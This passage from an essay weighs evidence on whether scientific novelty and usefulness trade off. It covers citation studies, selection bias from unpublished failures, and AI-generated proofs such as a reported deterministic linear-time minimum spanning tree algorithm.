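Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They built a statistical model to predict which combinations of topics would appear the following year. In the model, a combination is more likely if its topics are popular and have been close to each other in earlier work. They measured a paper's novelty as the surprisal of its combination, so less probable combinations score higher. They calculated a second novelty score from the combination of journals that a paper cites.

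A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising combinations of topics were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely, and those that were most surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

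The two kinds of surprise can differ greatly. One of the most cited papers of all time introduced a program for searching protein and DNA databases. Its combination of journals was more surprising than that of 97% of papers, but its combination of topics was more surprising than that of only 15%.

The model needs only topics and journals, but a paper's wording may also show how surprising it is. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) studied over two million papers and found that those recognised as surprising breakthroughs were harder for language models to predict.

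Citations show that other researchers used or at least noticed a paper, so they are better evidence of utility than a rating of a proposal. But *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026), a study of 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications*, raises the concern that citation counts undervalue some combinations of new theory, methods and results.

A bigger problem is that failed projects rarely become papers. An invented example shows how this can reverse the result.

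| | Familiar combinations | Surprising combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Papers published | 600 | 80 |
| Hits | 60 | 40 |
| Hits per published paper | 10% | 50% |
| Hits per project started | 6% | 4% |

Someone who sees only the published papers will conclude that surprising combinations are five times as likely to succeed, but a scientist choosing a project would have a better chance of a hit with a familiar combination.

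Shi and Evans acknowledge that they studied only papers that had passed peer review, and they expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on the scepticism novel work faces there. Selection also begins before peer review. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), novel proposals tend to get lower ratings from funders, and risky research leads to fewer papers because journals prefer positive results.

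Scientists also choose which of their possible projects to pursue. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that 26 language models had proposed from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The estimated effect on a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis was 0.31 for its probability of being true, 0.13 for its feasibility and 0.12 for its novelty. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own work as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. The surprising projects that scientists start may therefore be ones they had unusually good reasons to believe in.

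A preference for familiar work could also come from the rater's own background. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, research group leaders rated AI-proposed collaborations lower when the partners' fields were further apart. But each leader was one of the proposed partners, so the distance between the fields was also the distance from the leader's own field.

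The missing failures matter much less for the claim that novelty and utility limit each other than for the claim that novel ideas tend to be less useful. Some highly surprising papers were each used by thousands of researchers, and that is true whatever happened to the unpublished projects. But the correlation between novelty and utility among published papers can differ completely from the correlation among all the ideas that researchers tried.

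### Proofs found by AI

In mathematics, utility can be a strict logical constraint. Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A single invalid step therefore makes a proof fail, just as a single forbidden label made a walk in the graph task worthless. A solution to an open problem is also new by definition. OpenAI's mistake with the Erdős problems shows the need to check that a problem really is open, though an overlooked solution is much less likely for a famous problem.

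One such problem concerns minimum spanning trees. If a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every town. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a deterministic linear-time algorithm, one that makes no random choices and takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. No algorithm can do fundamentally better, because it has to read the cost of every link at least once.

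In a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had just posted a paper with such an algorithm. According to Aaronson, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the work.

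In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the user djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. By the same count, fewer were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a single year.

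These results count against Schapiro and colleagues' 2025 doubt about the long-term creative potential of language models "in their current form". If they meant that systems built on language models would never find something useful that experts had long failed to find, the spanning tree algorithm is a counterexample. The algorithm also counts against Cropley's claim of a permanent ceiling. But the models of late 2026 are far stronger than those of 2025, and often work as agents that can test and revise their attempts, so a narrower doubt about what the earlier models could do in a single attempt could still have been right.

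The results are also consistent with a tradeoff between novelty and utility within a model's attempts. Suppose a model tries 1,000 familiar approaches to a problem, of which 20 work, and 1,000 unusual ones, of which one works. Novelty and utility are then negatively correlated across the attempts, but the model has found an unusual proof that works. Someone who reads only that proof won't see the tradeoff, because the failed attempts are left out, as they are from published papers.

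Researchers could test whether novelty and utility conflict by keeping every attempt, scoring how far each one departs from known techniques, and comparing how often familiar and unusual attempts pass the checker.

Such a study would need a graded measure of novelty for proofs, which a count of solved problems doesn't provide. A proof that combines standard methods counts the same as one that introduces a new concept, and a problem can be hard without needing a very novel solution. In djbinder's LessWrong figures for the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support discounting the AI results on the grounds that models might mainly find counterexamples, which a large search can sometimes turn up without much new theory. But a proof that isn't a counterexample can still rely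 on familiar ideas.

It is also unclear how far success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. A computer can check thousands of formal proofs, so a system can make many unusual attempts even if many of them fail. When testing one idea takes a researcher about 100 hours, as in the 2025 study, most unusual ideas will never be tested.
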